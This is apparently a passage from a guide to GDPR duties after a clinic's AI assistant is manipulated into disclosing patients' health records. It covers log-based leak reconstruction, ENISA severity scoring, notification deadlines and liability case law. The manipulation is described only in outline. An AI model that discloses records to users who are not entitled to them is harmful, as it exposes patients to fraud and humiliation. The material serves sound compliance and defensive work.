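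The clinic's discount is in some ways easier to protect than a system prompt. It is a specific figure, so the clinic can tell a court what the secret is. The clinic's competitors would benefit from knowing it. If Brandt worked for one of them and had registered as a patient under a false name, he would have used misrepresentation to get it. The clinic would have difficulty showing that it took reasonable measures, because it left the figure in records that a patient-facing assistant could read. Removing the discount from those records would be evidence that the clinic treated it as a secret.

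Staff can lose a secret without an attacker. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, decided in January 2026, a federal court in California dismissed a woman's claim that OpenAI had used ideas she developed with its public AI tool. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* explains that she had voluntarily shared the ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential, which the court considered inconsistent with reasonable measures to keep them secret. The ruling does not bind other courts and did not deal with business accounts whose contracts promise confidentiality. But if the clinic's manager pasted the laboratory contract into a public chatbot to summarize it, a competitor who later learned of the discount could argue that it was no longer a secret.

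## How serious a breach is, who must report it and who is liable

Suppose Maria Keller complains to her dental clinic that Tom Brandt knows about her root canal, although she has told nobody, and the clinic suspects its AI assistant. The clinic has to find out what the assistant disclosed, to whom and how often before it can judge how serious the leak is or whether to report it.

### Reconstructing the leak

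It is better to start with the records the application fetched than to search the stored replies for Keller's name or insurance number, because that search will miss a translation, a summary or the last four digits. If the clinic logged every database lookup, it can list the conversations in which the application put a record belonging to someone other than the logged-in patient into the prompt. The model could have passed on a stored record only if it was in the prompt, so the wording of the reply does not matter at this stage.

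Suppose the assistant has held 6,000 conversations and 240 are on the list. In many of the 240, the application may have fetched the wrong record without the model mentioning it. Staff can read all 240 in a day or two. They should not leave this to a language-model judge, because the best one that Ahrend and colleagues tested missed about one leak in seven. If the clinic had logged the lookups but not the replies, it would know only that at most 240 conversations contained a leak.

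This method does not work for the receptionist's assistant, because that assistant opens other people's records all day for good reasons. The clinic instead has to examine what left the system, such as e-mails the assistant sent and web addresses it requested.

The logs identify an account but not necessarily the person who used it, as when Keller's brother picked up her phone. The clinic should also look for messages like Brandt's in other accounts, in case he shared his wording or somebody else found it. It can send his messages to a copy of the assistant that holds invented patient records. If the copy does not leak, that is only weak evidence that the original did not.

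The EDPB suggests analyzing logs to detect breaches, and notes that a log can itself be personal data about the person whose actions it records. The clinic therefore has to protect its logs and decide how long to keep them. If it deletes them after a week, it probably won't be able to investigate a complaint like Keller's.

### The EDPB's risk factors

The clinic's duties depend on the risk to the people whose data got out, not on harm to its own reputation. The EDPB tells organisations to consider how likely harm is and how severe it would be, and lists seven factors to weigh.

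| Factor | At the clinic |
|---|---|
| Type of breach | Disclosing Keller's treatment could embarrass her, while deleting her allergy entry could endanger her |
| Nature, sensitivity and volume of the data | Health data is sensitive, and a treatment together with an insurance number is worse than either alone |
| Ease of identification | A reply with Keller's name identifies her at once, while one about "patient 0417" may not |
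| Severity of the consequences | Fraud, humiliation or damage to reputation, especially if the effects last |
| Characteristics of the people affected | Children and other vulnerable patients may face greater danger |
| Characteristics of the organisation | A clinic's records pose a greater threat than a newspaper's mailing list |
| Number of people affected | A leak about 200 patients usually does more harm than a leak about one |

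Data that looks harmless can endanger a particular person. Disclosing a name and address usually does little harm, for example, but the EDPB notes that it can be serious if an adopted child's birth parent receives the adoptive parent's details. The clinic gave appointment times the lowest weight in its test with planted records, but if a patient has left a violent partner, he can learn from her next appointment where to find her.

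The risk also depends on who receives the data. When the clinic's bookkeeper received Keller's treatment notes by accident, the clinic could ask him to delete them and had good reason to expect that he would. The EDPB calls such a recipient "trusted" and accepts that this may make a risk unlikely, although a breach has still happened. Brandt set out to get the information, so the clinic cannot treat him as trusted.

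### ENISA's severity score

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has published a way of turning some of these factors into a number. Experts from the Greek and German data-protection authorities wrote ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013) with the agency, before the GDPR existed. The EDPB still mentions ENISA's method as something organisations may find useful. The formula is:

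*SE* = *DPC* × *EI* + *CB*

*DPC*, the data processing context, runs from 1 to 4. The basic score is 1 for simple data such as contact details, 2 for behavioural data such as location, 3 for financial data and 4 for sensitive data such as health. The organisation then raises or lowers this score to fit the case. For example, a supermarket's list of customers' names and telephone numbers scores 1, but a list of the same details from an online pharmacy for diabetics scores 3.

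*EI*, the ease of identification, is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. *CB*, the circumstances of the breach, adds at most 0.5 each for loss of confidentiality, loss of integrity, loss of availability and malicious intent. The total can therefore range from 0.25 to 6. A score below 2 is low, from 2 to below 3 medium, from 3 to below 4 high, and 4 or more very high.

Suppose Brandt obtained Keller's insurance number together with her name. ENISA's lists of data types do not include identity numbers, but the insurance number may count as health data, so the clinic might start at a score of 4. ENISA lowers the score to 2 when health data supports only general assumptions, and its example is the fact that somebody had a blood test in an emergency room. The clinic can reasonably use 2, because the number shows only that Keller has health insurance and visits a dentist.

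A name with an identity number scores 1 for identification. Disclosure to known recipients adds 0.25, the figure ENISA gives for a case in which customers could open other customers' accounts. Brandt's intent adds 0.5. The severity score is 2 × 1 + 0.75 = 2.75, which is medium.

Suppose the assistant gave him 200 dental histories with patients' names, birth dates and e-mail addresses. The context scores 4, identification scores 1 and the circumstances again add 0.75, so the total is 4 × 1 + 0.75 = 4.75, or very high. The table adds a variant of each case.

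| Leak to Brandt | *DPC* | *EI* | *CB* | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance number with Keller's name | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | Medium |
| Insurance number alone | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | Low |
| 200 histories with names, birth dates and e-mail addresses | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 4.75 | Very high |
| 200 histories under patient codes | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | Low |

The score for the insurance number depends almost entirely on the first judgement. The total would have been 1.75, or low, if the clinic had classed the number as simple data, and 4.75 if it had kept the basic score for health data. A context score of 2 reflects what the number reveals about Keller but does not account for what somebody could do with it, such as claiming treatment in her name. The EDPB counts identity theft among the possible harms, so the clinic has reason to treat "medium" as too low.

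The number of patients does not affect the score, so a single named history would also score 4.75. ENISA's method has a separate flag for breaches that affect more than 100 people, which the clinic would attach to both leaks of 200 histories.

The low score for the coded histories is the hardest to accept because, as with patient 0417, a colleague may still recognise whose history it is. If the clinic therefore raised the identification score to 0.75, the total would be 3.75, or high. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, adapted the method for its own staff and adds the three numbers instead of multiplying the first two. With ENISA's scales, that would give the coded histories 5 and the named ones 5.75, so replacing names with codes would lower the score far less than under ENISA's formula.

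ENISA's method helps the clinic compare leaks and explain its reasoning to an authority, but it does not determine whether the clinic must notify anyone. ENISA left authorities to set the level at which organisations should inform people, and warned against drawing legal conclusions from the scores.

### The three duties under the GDPR

The clinic must keep a record of every personal data breach, including those it does not report. The record must cover the facts, the effects and what the clinic did about them. The authority can ask to see these records. A record is probably enough for the bookkeeper's accidental reading.

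The clinic must also notify the data-protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must do so without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If it takes longer than 72 hours, it must give the reasons for the delay. The clinic must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records were affected, the likely consequences, and what it has done or plans to do in response. It must also name someone the authority can contact.

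Seventy-two hours may be too short to read 240 conversations and test a copy of the assistant. The EDPB therefore accepts approximate numbers and notification in phases. The clinic can report that Brandt obtained at least one patient's treatment and send the final count later. If the investigation finds that no breach occurred, the clinic can correct the report without a penalty. If several patients used the same manipulation within a short time to get the same type of data, the clinic may be able to report those breaches together.

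When a breach is likely to result in a high risk, the clinic must also tell the people affected without undue delay. The EDPB says damage "should be considered likely to occur" when a breach involves health data, which suggests that the clinic should tell Keller about the leak of her root canal record and the 200 patients about the leak of their histories. The case for telling Keller about the insurance number is less clear because of its medium score, but telling her is safer, since she can warn her insurer and check for claims she did not make.

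The message should be in plain language and separate from newsletters and other routine messages, and it should explain what Keller can do to protect herself. The EDPB also advises against using a channel compromised by the breach, so the clinic should not send the message through the assistant.

The GDPR has three exceptions to the duty to tell people about a breach, and none applies to the clinic. The first covers data made unreadable, for example by encryption, but Brandt received a readable reply. The second covers organisations that remove the high risk by acting immediately, but Brandt would still know what he had read even if the clinic closed his account. The third covers cases where contacting people would take disproportionate effort, but the clinic has its patients' addresses.

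An organisation that fails to notify the authority or the people affected when required can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authority can treat inadequate security as a separate violation.

### When an outsider reports the weakness

The 72 hours start when the clinic becomes aware of the breach. The EDPB defines awareness as having a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a report from an individual, a journalist or another source, an organisation can investigate for a short time before it counts as aware. The EDPB does not specify how many hours the investigation can take but expects it to begin as soon as possible.

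Suppose a security researcher e-mails the clinic at 10 a.m. on Tuesday to say that its assistant can disclose other patients' data, without giving an example. The clinic knows of a possible weakness but not yet of a breach. At 4 p.m. on Wednesday, it finds the researcher's conversation in its logs and sees that the assistant's reply included another patient's treatment. The clinic is now aware of a breach and has until 4 p.m. on Saturday to notify the authority.

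If the researcher had attached a screenshot showing Keller's treatment, the clinic would have much less time to investigate. The EDPB considers an organisation aware once a third party gives it clear evidence of an unauthorised disclosure. A chatbot's reply is weaker evidence than a misdirected letter, because the model may have invented the treatment. But the clinic can compare the screenshot with Keller's record in a few minutes, so it would struggle to justify a delay of more than a few hours.

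The clinic cannot postpone the deadline by leaving the e-mail unread. The EDPB says that failing to act promptly on an alert could amount to a failure to notify if a breach did occur. The clinic therefore needs an address for security reports and somebody responsible for reading them.

A clinic that reproduces the weakness but has no logs may be unable to tell whether anyone exploited it. The EDPB requires notification when an organisation loses an unencrypted USB key, even if nobody can tell whether a stranger read it, because the organisation has certainly lost access to the data. The clinic still has access to its data, so the example does not settle its case. A precautionary notification carries no penalty, so notifying would be sensible if patients had used the assistant for months while the weakness existed.

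The researcher might instead write to the model provider. If the provider is the clinic's processor and finds that the clinic's data has been compromised, it must tell the clinic without undue delay and does not have to assess the risk first. In principle, the clinic becomes aware when the provider informs it. A report to NVIDIA about a fault in NeMo Guardrails would not lead to the same notification, because NVIDIA has no list of who runs its open-source software and no duty under the GDPR to notify them. Deployers therefore have to follow its security notices themselves.

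### The proposed 96-hour deadline

The Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025, may change both the deadline and the threshold for notifying the authority. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the proposal would allow 96 hours, limit notification to higher-risk breaches and introduce a common reporting template.

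The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the longer deadline and the higher threshold in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. They opposed the Commission's changes to the definition of personal data. The Council's position of 21 October 2026 also sets a 96-hour deadline and would require notification only when a breach is likely to result in a high risk, as Lewis Silkin reports. The Council wants an entry point for reports in each member state instead of the single EU entry point the Commission wanted.

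None of this is law yet. As of 24 November 2026, negotiations could not begin until Parliament had adopted its position, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. Lewis Silkin reports that EU leaders aim to finish all their simplification packages by the end of 2027. Until a new law applies, the clinic must report a breach within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to create a risk.

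The proposal is separate from the changes to the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, that came from the same package. The EU adopted those changes on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. They have been in force since July and postpone the obligations for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but they do not change the deadline for reporting data breaches.

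Under a high-risk threshold, organisations would have to notify the authority only of breaches serious enough that they must also tell the people affected. This would spare authorities many reports of minor errors, and a clinic with a small leak could spend its time repairing the assistant. But the clinic would judge its own breach with less supervision. At present, an authority that receives a report of a medium-risk leak can disagree with the clinic's rating and order it to inform Keller. Under the proposal, a clinic that wrongly rated the same leak as medium-risk might tell neither her nor the authority. Leaks from assistants are especially prone to this mistake because the rating can depend on how the clinic scores a single insurance number.

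### Deployer, model provider and framework maker

The clinic is the controller because it decided to connect patient records to an assistant and chose the purpose for doing so. It remains responsible for reporting breaches even if its contract allows the model provider to submit the notification.

The provider is usually the clinic's processor, but it is a controller for any use of the data that it decides on itself, such as training its next model on patients' conversations for its own purposes. The GDPR also requires the clinic to hire only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of proper protection.

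Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controllers and processors to have security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the nature of the processing. The provider's duty covers its own systems, such as the servers that store prompts. If a fault there showed one clinic's prompts to another, the provider would have failed in that duty.

Brandt's leak is different because the clinic put Keller's record into the prompt, and the provider had no way of knowing that the person typing was not entitled to read it. The clinic could argue that the provider had promised in their contract that the model would follow the deployer's instructions ahead of the user's. That does little to excuse the clinic towards Keller, because the clinic chose to rely on the model following its instructions to protect her data.

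The maker of a guardrail framework is generally neither a controller nor a processor if its software runs on the deployer's own machines, because it never handles the data. The GDPR's preamble encourages software makers to consider data protection but places no duty on them. If the clinic sends its text to a detection service that the maker hosts, the maker becomes a processor and takes on a processor's security and notification duties.

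The clinic therefore has little chance of passing its liability on to NVIDIA. NeMo Guardrails is free, and its open-source licence excludes warranties and most liability. A vendor of paid guardrails may have promised more, but probably not that data would never leak. The EU's new product-liability rules cover software, but a loss of privacy alone is not enough for a claim under them.

The clinic can settle much of what it will need during an incident in its contract with the provider. The GDPR requires a contract between controller and processor, and the EDPB recommends that it specify how the processor will report breaches. The GDPR's deadline for these reports, "without undue delay", is vague, so the clinic could ask for notice within 24 hours. The contract should also cover which logs the provider keeps, how quickly the clinic can get them, whether the provider may use prompts for training,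 and which other companies receive the data. The clinic should also ask for notice of changes to the model, so it knows when to repeat its leak test.

### Compensation and the Bulgarian tax agency case

The leading judgment on liability after an attack is the Court of Justice's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21. In 2019, hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and published data about more than six million people on the internet. Several hundred of them sued. One, known as VB, claimed 1,000 leva, about €510, for her fear that someone might misuse her data, blackmail her or assault her. The Bulgarian court hearing her appeal asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

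The Court held that a disclosure does not by itself prove inadequate security, because Article 32 requires only measures appropriate to the risk, and some attacks will succeed despite them. A national court must therefore examine the risks of the particular processing and whether the measures suited them. It cannot treat an expert's report as always necessary or always sufficient, so a favourable test of a guardrail would be only one piece of the clinic's evidence.

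This seems to favour the clinic, but the Court also held that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate, so Keller does not have to explain how the assistant works or where it failed. The clinic would have to justify giving the assistant a login that opened all 2,000 records and protecting those records with an instruction and a check for nine-digit numbers. NVIDIA and OWASP both advise against leaving access decisions to the model, and the clinic could have tied each lookup to the logged-in patient at modest cost. The clinic would probably lose on this point.

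Another deployer might win. Suppose a company used Microsoft 365 Copilot with every employee's permissions set correctly, and before Microsoft fixed them, an outsider exploited the flaws that Cato AI Labs disclosed in December 2026. The company did not design the assistant and could not have repaired it. It would still have to show that giving Copilot access to the exposed documents was reasonable, but its case would be much stronger than the clinic's.

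The clinic also cannot avoid paying merely because Brandt caused the disclosure. The Court held that an organisation escapes liability for damage caused by a third party only if it proves that it is in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A clinic that breached Article 32 and thereby made the manipulation possible could not prove this. Keller could also claim against the provider, but only if the provider had broken a duty that the GDPR places on processors or had acted against the clinic's lawful instructions. If both were responsible for the same damage, she could recover the full amount from either, and the two would then divide the cost.

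The Court held on VB's own claim that fear of misuse can be compensable damage even if no misuse has occurred. The claimant must prove the fear, and the national court must check that it is well founded in the circumstances. Keller's fear would be easy to understand if Brandt had her insurance number, since he made an effort to get it.

The Court set a limit a month later in *BL v MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), case C-687/21. Staff at a German electronics shop had mistakenly handed a customer's contract papers to someone else and recovered them about half an hour later. The Court held that if the recipient demonstrably never learned what the papers contained, the customer cannot claim for the mere fear that the recipient might have copied them. This could protect a deployer whose assistant sent a file to the wrong account, if the deployer's logs showed that nobody opened it. It would not help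 the clinic against Keller, because Brandt read the reply in his chat window.

The Court did not decide how much VB should receive. If each of the 200 patients whose dental histories leaked recovered the sum she claimed, the clinic would owe about €102,000, but actual awards depend on national courts and on what each patient can prove.
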